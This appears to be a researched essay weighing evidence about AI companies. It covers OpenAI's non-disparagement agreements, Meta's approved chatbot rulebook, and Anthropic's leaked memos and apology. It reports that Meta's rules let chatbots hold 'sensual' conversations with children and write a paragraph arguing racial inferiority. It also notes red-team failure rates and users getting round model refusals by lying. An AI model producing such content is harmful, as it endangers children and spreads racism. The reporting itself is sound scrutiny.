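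The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to a departing employee banned "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" intended to harm the company's reputation. The ban had no end date and no general exception for true criticism. The employee also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser and close family. If the employee broke either rule, OpenAI could take back the equity. The Aestas agreement allowed 60 days to sign the release, but the release itself lapsed unless the employee signed it within seven.

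OpenAI could also put pressure on former employees less openly, by limiting who could sell their units. Nobody can sell units in a private company on a stock exchange, so staff relied on "tender offers", occasional sales that the company organises. The Aestas agreement let its manager, an OpenAI company, decide which holders could take part. A former employee who kept every unit might therefore still be unable to sell them.

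Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements in Vox in May 2024, the same week that Leike and Sutskever left. People had been wondering why former staff said so little. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her explanation that the agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI "for the rest of their lives". Even admitting that the agreement existed breached it. Futurism quotes her estimate that each person probably had millions of dollars in equity at risk.

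### What Altman knew

Altman apologised within days. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was "genuinely embarrassed", and that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Vox then published leaked company documents with the signatures of senior executives, and Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Altman's name is on the signature page of the Aestas agreement, and the name of Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, is on the exit letter.

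The signature shows that Altman formally approved the rule for cancelling vested equity that he said he had been unaware of, but it doesn't show that he had read it. The rule is one paragraph on about the fiftieth page of a dense legal document, and chief executives sign many such documents on their lawyers' advice. He would have signed whether or not he knew about the rule, so the signature alone is only weak evidence that he was lying. The rule also doesn't mention criticism, which appears only in the exit papers. An email in which a lawyer explained to him how the two documents worked together would be far stronger evidence.

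OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, but that is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a company doesn't need to carry out such a threat if nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It dropped the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from the ban on criticism. The ban remained only where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, apologised for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us".

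In July, the senators asked whether OpenAI would also stop using tender offers to penalise critics. OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel equity, which did not settle the question about tender offers. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote separately that he was concerned the agreements were stifling disclosures to regulators. The release let people give information to government agencies, but they had to give up any money they might recover by doing so.

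Anthropic had used a milder version of these agreements. By July 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had written on the site that Anthropic, too, had asked staff to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had routinely included such clauses in its severance agreements, which pay people when they leave, and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed.

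The difference matters to the person leaving, because OpenAI's staff stood to lose what they had already earned, often most of their wealth, while someone who turns down severance pay only gives up new money. But both kinds of clause limit what outsiders can learn from former staff to a similar degree.

### What bought silence does to the evidence

Outsiders can normally learn something when people leave a company and don't complain. Suppose each person who leaves a reckless company has a 30% chance of criticising it in public, and each person who leaves a careful one has a 5% chance. If ten people leave and decide independently, the probability that none of them criticises the company is 0.7^10 ≈ 0.03 if it is reckless and 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60 if it is careful. An outsider who initially thought the two equally likely should be about 95% confident that the company is careful after all ten stay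 silent.

Now suppose that all ten would lose a fortune by speaking, and that this cuts each one's probability of criticizing the company to 0.01 if it is reckless and 0.002 if it is careful. The probability that all ten stay silent is then about 0.90 at the reckless company and 0.98 at the careful one. Silence that the company has bought this way is almost no evidence of care, and should raise the reader's confidence that the company is careful only from 50% to 52%.

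The secrecy rule did more harm than the ban on criticism. A reader who knows about the ban can discount the silence and stay near 50%, but one who doesn't will do the first calculation and end up at 95%. Until May 2024, almost everyone outside OpenAI did not know about the ban, including legislators and people deciding whether to work there.

After the terms became public, some former staff replied to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, to say whether they had signed a non-disparagement agreement and whether OpenAI had released them from it. Silence can be informative too, because anyone who is free to criticise OpenAI can easily say so, and a refusal to answer suggests that the person may still be bound.

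One former employee who signed, and who later worked at METR, did not feel silenced. This person had assumed that OpenAI could not possibly mean to sue people for saying reasonable things, and had never thought it might take back equity. The agreements' effect therefore depended on how literally people took them. The figure of 0.01 is probably too low for someone like this employee, but it may be about right for someone who had just read the contract with a lawyer.

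### A witness who expected to pay

Kokotajlo refused to sign the contract, even though he expected to lose his vested equity, which he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, before the terms were public. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

His refusal was a costly signal from a witness rather than from a company. Someone who thought OpenAI was behaving well would have had little reason to give up so much money for the right to criticise it. He could have hoped for fame or influence as a critic, but neither was assured when he decided, and few people would risk most of their savings for the chance of either. He might also have refused on principle, without any particular criticism in mind, but his stated reason for leaving makes that unlikely. OpenAI's announcement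 in May meant that he would keep the equity, but this doesn't weaken the signal, because he expected to lose it when he refused.

So outsiders can be nearly certain that he believed what he said. That doesn't show he was right, since a mistaken person with the same conviction would have made the same sacrifice. Suppose a researcher in his position would come to think OpenAI reckless with probability 0.6 if it was reckless and 0.3 if it wasn't, because colleagues can share a gloomy outlook and hear only part of what goes on. Even perfect proof of his belief would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would move a reader from 50% to 67% that OpenAI was reckless. That figure could be higher if he had better access to the facts, but not if he had sacrificed more.

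The same limit applies to the resignations. Leaving a well-paid job is usually costly, but safety researchers could find work at OpenAI's competitors, and Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned. The other safety researchers who left came from different teams, but people at one company influence each other, so their departures weren't fully independent judgements.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo joined other current and former staff of AI companies in an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. He accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* asked for more detail. That complaint was fair, because outsiders can't check an accusation of recklessness the way they can check a budget or a test record. But Kokotajlo made at least one specific claim. He was the former employee who told the New York Times about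 the unapproved GPT-4 test in India, which Microsoft eventually confirmed.

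## Meta's internal rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a rulebook for chatbots that Meta had formally approved. Most of the evidence about OpenAI came from individuals, so a sceptic can attribute much of it to somebody's mood or grievance. That is harder to do with a document the company approved.

The rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report.

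Many of the rules distinguished acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. The limit on roleplay in the first row comes from a passage quoted in *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, and everything else in the table comes from the Reuters report.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a child | "Romantic or sensual" talk | Describing sexual actions in roleplay |
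| A child's looks | Praising the child's attractiveness, even to a shirtless eight-year-old | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Other hate speech |
| False claims | An article claiming that a living British royal has chlamydia, with a note that this is untrue | The same article without the note |
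| Violent pictures | Someone punching or kicking an elderly person | Death or gore |
| Sexualised pictures of Taylor Swift | Swift holding an enormous fish, to deflect the request | Swift topless |

According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The rules allowed chatbots to flirt with children but did not require it, so a contractor who saw a chatbot flirt with a child had no reason to mark the answer as a fault.

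Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' speech rules at Stanford Law School, was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material, such as the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces it itself.

In public, Meta presented itself as a protector of children. Belanger (2025) noted in *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* that the company had removed large numbers of child predators from Facebook and Instagram earlier that summer, arguably its biggest purge. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that "clear policies" already banned content that sexualised children and sexualised roleplay between adults and minors.

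### Could the passages have been a mistake?

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Stone said the passages about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta had removed them that month, after Reuters sent questions. It had not revised the other passages Reuters raised, and it declined to release the new version.

Stone conceded that the rulebook conflicted with Meta's public policy, though Meta could have argued that a "sensual" conversation was not "sexualised" if it stopped short of sexual acts. On his account, Meta described one policy to the public while its trainers worked from another, which probably did more to shape the chatbots. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban inconsistently, but that doesn't explain much, since a contractor who followed the approved standards exactly would have allowed these conversations.

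A rulebook this long will probably contain some mistakes. Suppose it has 500 worked examples, and a careful company has a 0.2% chance of getting each one badly wrong. The chance of at least one bad example is then 1 − 0.998^500 ≈ 0.63, so a reporter who finds one has learned little about the company. Three departments approved the rules, but that doesn't prove anyone read every page, just as Altman's signature on the Aestas agreement didn't prove he had read it.

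But Reuters found several passages on the same subject, and one was a general permission rather than an example. The passages also set limits, such as the one at age 13. Someone who sets a limit has usually thought about what it allows and forbids, so a drafting mistake is unlikely. Somebody probably chose these rules, and the reviewers either agreed or didn't notice. If they didn't notice, "erroneous" is a fair description, but then Meta's review failed on the subject where it most needed to work.

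The timing also counts against Meta, because the company had good reasons to check its rules earlier. Senator Edward Markey had written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the chatbots in September 2023, and in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. The passages stayed in the rulebook for about another four months. Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* complains that the company revised the rules only after Reuters found them. Without the earlier warnings, that would prove little, because a company can't correct an error before somebody spots it.

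Meta's rules did forbid some sexual content involving children, and its own safety staff had argued for stricter limits, so Markey's conclusion that Meta "fundamentally has no regard for child safety" goes too far.

### Why a rule counts for more than a remark

Three departments had approved Meta's rules, so the company could not say that they recorded a passing thought, as Greg Brockman could say of his journal. The rules were also still in force while Meta was telling the public that it protected minors.

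Meta wrote the rulebook for the people who trained its chatbots. Unlike an executive writing to reassure staff, Meta had little reason to mislead these readers, because they would then have trained the chatbots wrongly. The rulebook is therefore good evidence of which answers Meta had decided to tolerate.

The rules are weaker evidence of why Meta tolerated this behavior, or of how much its top executives knew. In a large company, fairly junior staff may write a rule that senior people approve without much thought. Outsiders needed other records to connect the rules to the people who could keep or drop Meta's promises, and a lawsuit in New Mexico produced some.

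### What Meta's staff wrote in 2024

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the dangers Facebook and Instagram posed to children. He later asked for records about the chatbots. Meta objected that they were irrelevant to the case and that producing them so close to the trial was "entirely infeasible". Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Torrez won the argument at a hearing on 7 November 2025.

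Some of the resulting emails and messages became public on 26 January 2026. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters report, describes an argument inside Meta around the time it released its AI companions, in early 2024. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic companions that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed, because "it sexualizes minors".

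Zuckerberg apparently agreed with them on that point. In a February message, an employee whose name was redacted relayed Zuckerberg's view that adults should not have romantic conversations with under-age characters, and that Meta should block "explicit" conversations with at least its younger teenage users. Stone cited these instructions in Meta's defence, and they weaken the state's claim that Zuckerberg rejected his safety staff's advice.

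Other records support the state. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed" and an emphasis on choice and "non-censorship", though the "racier" conversation he wanted to allow was for adults. In March, two employees discussed his rejection of parental controls. One wrote that they had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI managers had refused, "stating Mark decision". The exchange also mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18.

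None of the published messages came from Zuckerberg. The remark about parental controls is third-hand, because an employee was reporting what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision. Managers sometimes cite their boss to end an argument. The state's lawyers chose which messages to file, and Stone accused them of "cherry-picking". The meeting summary is probably more reliable than the chat, because its author had a duty to record what happened and others at the meeting could have corrected it.

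Even with these doubts, the messages weaken the claim that the rulebook misstated company policy. In 2024, Meta's staff were planning romantic chatbots for minors, and Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to keep explicit conversation away from younger teenagers. The rulebook similarly allowed romance but forbade descriptions of sexual acts. The passages therefore look more like a product decision than a mistake where teenagers are concerned. "Erroneous" is a more plausible description of the passage about the eight-year-old, because nothing in the published messages suggests that anyone senior wanted chatbots to flirt with young children.

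Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked in an email whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for" and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". He was partly concerned with Meta's reputation, but his email shows that a senior executive had considered the risk to teenagers.

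### What the chatbots did in practice

A chatbot's rules don't show how often it gives the answers they permit, which may be rare. It may also break the rules often.

Meta failed to enforce even the permissive limits it had set for its chatbots. The Wall Street Journal found that the chatbots included overtly sexualised under-age characters and that some gave graphic descriptions of prepubescent bodies. The rulebook banned sexual descriptions of children under 13, and Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed under-age romantic characters for adults more than a year earlier. These findings support Stone's admission that enforcement was inconsistent, although he was describing the stricter public policy.

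Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who testified in the New Mexico case, cited a June 2025 report on Meta's own "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The chatbot failed in 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm. Meta replied that these results were the reason it never launched the product, according to *Meta shares truth about troubled AI chatbot*.

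If so, the figures don't show what children saw, and Meta deserves some credit for not launching the chatbot. How much depends on what it gave up, which it hasn't disclosed. The tests also suggest that Meta's approach to the problem was inconsistent. In June 2025 some of its staff were checking whether a chatbot would protect children from sexual exploitation, while the approved rules for other chatbots still allowed "sensual" conversations with children.

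### Inquiries, product changes and settlements

Politicians reacted quickly to the rulebook. On 15 August 2025 Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg, telling him to preserve all relevant records and produce documents for Congress (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). Later that month, 44 attorneys general warned 13 technology companies that they would answer for products that harmed children, and singled out Meta, according to Particle.news' *44 Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Over Child Safety Failures*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven companies about chatbots and young people. Senators from both parties introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

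Meta first blocked its chatbots from discussing romance and self-harm with teenagers, as The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reported. In January 2026 it removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version. That probably protected teenagers better than any statement, but it is weak evidence that Meta had come to care more about safety. Meta acted days before its internal messages became public and weeks before the New Mexico trial, when even a company indifferent to safety would have wanted to look careful.

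When the trial opened in February, Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content "does get past" its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone", he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). Huff was talking about Facebook and Instagram. His argument would work badly for the chatbots, because a parent warned that safeguards sometimes fail would not guess that Meta's own rules allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child.

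The jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. In August a judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and added $567 million and five years of supervised reforms. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists the main claims and reforms, none of which mentions chatbots. But the verdict does bear on Meta's honesty, because the jury found that the company hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

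A much larger case ended on 26 August 2026, when Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had also presided over Musk's case, approved a settlement between Meta and most of the states. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts the cost at between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years, part of which depends on whether competitors accept similar rules. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The states' claims had relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained from Meta, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

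Meta denied all liability. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reported that Virginia's attorney general said the company had "intentionally deceived the public" for years. Meta (2026) said the settlement built on its "longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens". If the 2024 messages are accurate, those efforts had not included letting parents turn off its chatbots.

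The settlement resolved claims about addictive design and children's data that the states had brought in October 2023, before Meta released its AI companions. It left the states free to pursue certain other investigations of Meta, listed in a letter from Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. The letter was not attached to the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the list includes the chatbots. On the day of the settlement, Weiser said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

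Under the settlement, Meta has to answer to an independent auditor and a court on matters such as how long teenagers can use Instagram, but it still mostly chooses its own restrictions on what its chatbots may say to them. Some states have begun to legislate. A California law requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to remind minors every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* reported that nearly every state attorney general urged Congress in November 2026 to strengthen protections for minors online.

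## Two leaked memos by Anthropic's chief executive

Meta called its chatbot rules "erroneous" after Reuters obtained a copy. The press has also published two messages that Dario Amodei wrote to Anthropic staff. He stood by the first, a July 2025 message about taking money from Gulf states. He disowned the second, a memo about OpenAI and the Trump administration, and apologised the day after it leaked in March 2026.

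Amodei sent both messages to staff on Slack, where he often writes at length. According to *Dario's big leak* (Heath, 2026), such messages almost never leak, and Heath could find only these two. Amodei therefore had some reason to expect privacy, which makes his words better evidence of what he thought. But he needed his employees' good opinion, whereas Greg Brockman had no readers to please when he wrote his journal.

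### The case for taking Gulf money

Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, in a message that *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates to 20 July 2025. This was hard to reconcile with his public argument, cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", partly so that authoritarian states could not overpower them. A year earlier he had turned down Saudi money, citing national security.

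He argued that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier", meaning among the makers of the most capable models. He conceded that the deals would enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a very difficult principle to run a business on.

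Amodei then distinguished between taking an authoritarian government's money and giving it AI hardware. He still thought giving it hardware was dangerous, so Anthropic would not build data centres in the region. He called selling Claude there a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage rules. He blamed the United States for failing to stop a race in which companies got "deeper and deeper in bed with the Middle East".

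He expected people to call this hypocrisy, predicting a "comms headache" and describing the media as "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid". Tangermann accused him of abandoning his conscience for money in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of "Ethical AI" Startup Anthropic*, and Kurko (2025) called the plan an "ethical reversal" in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*.

The charge is partly fair. Amodei's distinction is real, because a government can seize a data centre on its territory but can't use a minority shareholding to train a model. But an investor has some influence over a company that will need its money again, and the national security worry about Saudi money seems to apply to Saudi Arabia's neighbours too. Anthropic's earlier restraint lasted only until the capital became valuable enough. A company that must stay on the frontier could also use the reason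 Amodei gave to drop almost any restraint that becomes expensive.

The message is still good evidence of what he thought, because he was admitting something awkward to the people most likely to mind. Many of his readers had joined Anthropic because of its ethics, and someone who only wanted to soothe them would have left out the word "dictators".

Anthropic stood by the plan and carried it out. Its funding announcements list Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among its investors in September 2025 and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, in February 2026. Amodei had insulted the governments behind these funds, but they still invested, presumably because they wanted the shares, so he had nothing to gain by taking his words back.

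### What Amodei wrote on 27 February 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over the terms on which the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. On Friday 27 February it let the Pentagon's deadline pass. President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then announced a Pentagon deal of its own, although Altman had told his staff the day before that he would push for the same limits as Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. (The courts have since split: a Californian court found a parallel designation unconstitutional and a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's, according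 to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in November 2026.)

Within a few hours, Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes it at length. His most detailed claims concerned OpenAI's contract, which accepted "all lawful purposes" and relied on a "safety layer" of technical checks. He judged such checks "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model can't determine whether a human will approve a strike before it happens, or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans, and that users can get round its refusals, often just by lying about the data.

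He also thought the legal safeguards were weak. The Pentagon's rule that a human must take part in decisions to fire weapons was only a policy, which Hegseth could change on his own. Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found the request "very suspicious" because that line alone exactly described the surveillance Anthropic feared most.

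His claims about people were harsher. He called Altman's statements "straight up lies" and accused him of undercutting public support for Anthropic so that the administration could punish it more easily. He wrote that OpenAI had accepted the deal because it "cared about placating employees", while Anthropic "actually cared about preventing abuses". He said "the real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic were that it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", and that it had supported AI regulation, told the truth about matters such as job losses and held to its limits. He called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch" and some of its supporters "Twitter morons".

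Amodei was also trying to persuade. He told his staff that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes", and that his main worry was that Altman's account might convince OpenAI's own employees. Many of his readers probably had friends at OpenAI, so he may have hoped they would pass on his arguments, even if he didn't want them to share the memo itself. Under the two-audience model, the memo is better evidence about engineering than about whether the company's motives were noble.

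### What he took back

The Information published the memo on Wednesday 4 March. Its programme notes for *TITV Breaking News* (2026) highlighted the remarks about "safety theater" and praise for Trump. Some later accounts made the memo sound worse. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* that Amodei had called Trump "a petty dictator", but the widely quoted phrase described the praise that Amodei thought Trump wanted.

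The leak seems to have hurt Anthropic. Albergotti reported that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, but that furious officials now felt encouraged to carry out the threat. Anthropic received the formal designation the same day. Hegseth had announced it five days earlier, so the memo more likely prevented a compromise than caused the designation.

On 5 March Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologised. He said that Anthropic had not leaked the post, that he had written it within hours of the government's announcements, and that it had been "a difficult day for the company". The parts that withdraw something are short:

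| Amodei's words | What he conceded | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| "I apologize for the tone of the post" | He should have put it differently | Whether its claims were true |
| "It does not reflect my careful or considered views" | He would not defend the post as written | Which of his considered views differ from it |
| "an out-of-date assessment of the current situation" | Events had moved on | Whether the assessment was right on 27 February |

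He did not identify any factual claim as false, and his apology doesn't mention Altman, the donations or the deleted phrase. It includes a small dig, that OpenAI itself had called the announcement of its deal confusing. He withdrew some rude words about other people but did not change Anthropic's safety promise. In the same statement, he repeated both exceptions and said Anthropic would challenge the designation in court.

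Amodei went slightly further in an interview with The Economist. NDTV reported that he said the memo was not a very "considered or refined" version of his thinking and that he had apologised to the officials he was dealing with. He also allowed that OpenAI might since have "improved" its terms, the closest he came to revising a claim. According to The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Apologizes to Administration Over Leaked Memo*, he said it had been wrong to write such a "casual" memo.

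### Why he would have apologised either way

A *retraction* is a public statement that withdraws, apologises for or disowns a leaked record. People often treat it as news about what the speaker believes. It is only news if a speaker who meant the words would have been less likely to make it, and Amodei was under pressure that would have moved almost anyone. The reporting by The Decoder, by Fortune (2026) and in Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* shows who could hurt the company:

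| Who | What they could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | End its contract with Anthropic and stop contractors from using Claude in military work | It formally designated Anthropic on 4 March |
| The president | Remove Claude from the rest of the government | Trump gave agencies six months, and the State Department began switching to OpenAI |
| Export control officials | Restrict sales of new models | They imposed controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, after users found a way round one model's safeguards |
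| Investors | Press for a settlement or withhold money | One person briefed on the matter complained of "an ego and diplomacy problem" |
| Business customers, about 80% of revenue | Leave to avoid trouble with the government | Microsoft's lawyers decided it could keep offering Claude outside defence work |
| Anthropic's own staff and users | Leave if Amodei gave in | New users had flocked to Claude because of his stand |

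Only the last group had a reason to punish Amodei for apologising. He gave them little cause, because he apologised for his tone and kept the exceptions they admired.

Anthropic described these dangers to investors when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. It also listed the Pentagon dispute and Amodei's reputation as risks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out that companies routinely include warnings about government policy, but few list both a dispute with the Pentagon and their chief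 executive's reputation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an apology spares Anthropic harm worth 20 but loses it respect worth 3 among its supporters. If Amodei meant the memo, disowning it also troubles his conscience, which takes away another 4. He then gains 13 by apologising if he meant it and 17 if he didn't, so he apologises either way. If the threatened harm were worth only 5, he would lose 2 by apologising for words he meant and gain 2 by apologising for words he didn't, so an apology would show that he hadn't meant them. The government's threat made the apology less informative in the same way that a large reward for credibility makes a delayed launch less informative.

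People don't follow their incentives perfectly, so an apology was not certain. Assuming a 95% chance of an apology if Amodei believed the memo and 98% if he did not, a reader who was 80% sure that he believed it should be about 79.5% sure after reading the apology. The apology is weak evidence because it was predictable. On the day of the leak, The Information's columnist Martin Peers more or less predicted it, writing that Amodei's best hope might be "a full-throated apology", at least for the remark about Trump.

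Amodei's apology corrected none of the memo's claims, and that omission might be more revealing than what he said. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that he still believed the memo. Suppose also that he would have corrected at least one claim with probability 0.5 if he had stopped believing it, and 0.1 if he still believed it. The lack of corrections would then raise the reader's confidence to 64%. But Amodei had other reasons to avoid details. A point-by-point correction would have repeated the insults. Anthropic was also about to sue, and its lawyers would hardly have wanted him to withdraw an account of the government's motives that might help their case. If those reasons lowered the first probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the reader's confidence would rise only to 53%.

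Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* argued that Amodei was apologising for the tone of an accurate account because the people threatening him disliked it. That fairly describes his incentives, but it doesn't show that he was lying when he called the memo ill-considered, since he could have been both under threat and sorry.

### The case for taking the apology at face value

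Amodei wrote the memo on what was probably the worst day in his company's history, within hours of three hostile or unwelcome announcements. People write things on such days that they wouldn't defend a week later. The insult to OpenAI's staff looks like an example. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* that people who sympathised with Anthropic criticised the memo because many of those staff had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits. Amodei could easily have regretted the insult without any pressure from Washington.

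Amodei's memo described OpenAI's contract in terms that were out of date by 5 March. OpenAI had agreed to stronger language early that week, before the memo leaked.

His softer tone also came before the leak. On Tuesday 3 March, he told an investor conference that Anthropic and the Pentagon had "much more in common than we have differences", and he used nearly the same words in the apology. He may have calmed down in four days, but he was speaking to investors, who wanted peace. In October 2025, Amodei had already written that Anthropic and the administration "want the same thing", and The Information reported that he stayed calm in public throughout the dispute. His public tone barely changed between Anthropic winning a large contract and being blacklisted, so it doesn't reveal much about what he believed at either time.

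Haste is a better explanation for the memo's insults than for its analysis. Amodei described a particular clause and the Pentagon's offer to drop its objections, and he gave reasons why a model can't police its own use. When he put a figure on the value of the safeguards, he wrote "our general sense", which suggests that he had discussed it with colleagues. He probably formed those judgements during the negotiations, before he had anything to be angry about.

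Outsiders can try to separate Amodei's anger from his beliefs by checking whether he expressed the same opinion when he was calm or under less threat. He did so about Altman's honesty. Years earlier, while working at OpenAI, he had compiled memos about Altman's alleged deceptions. In a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (June 2026), he said that he had left OpenAI because of "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty", and that he no longer trusted the people there. OpenAI could not punish him as the government could. The apology therefore did not mark a change in his opinion of Altman's company, although the interview concerned his years there and not the Pentagon deal.

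His opinion of the administration is harder to check, because he still had strong reasons to be polite. The prospectus does contain a sober version of one claim in the memo, warning investors that the government might punish Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Deliberately misleading investors about that would be a crime. A private message to staff after the apology, explaining what he did and didn't regret, would also be useful, but much less than before, because he would now expect it to leak.

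Anthropic's next military contract would be the best test of whether Amodei's private view of safeguards was sincere. If the company accepted technical checks in place of written limits, it would be relying on what he had called theatre. That would be strong evidence that he had not meant it or had since changed his mind.

### How the memo's claims held up

OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of whether Amodei's memo was right than of whether he believed it. Altman admitted the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI then added terms that prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired" personal information, and said the deal would not cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA. During his own negotiations, Amodei had pointed to bulk commercial data as the gap. If the first contract had clearly closed that gap,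 OpenAI would have had little need for the new clause.

So he was largely right about the first contract. The revision may not have fixed the problem. Lawyers and employees told the Financial Times that words like "deliberate" still let the government watch Americans "incidentally". Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said the safeguards were "still being negotiated" on the day the memo leaked.

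The changes don't support the accusation of lying, although Techdirt treated them as proof that the memo was accurate. A hasty negotiator who believed his contract was sound would also have fixed it once critics found the loophole. OpenAI had argued that domestic surveillance was already illegal and so outside "any lawful use", which was too optimistic but could have been an honest view. The changes also don't show whether OpenAI mainly wanted to placate its employees. It made them after a backlash from staff and the public, as a company would whether it cared about surveillance or staff morale.

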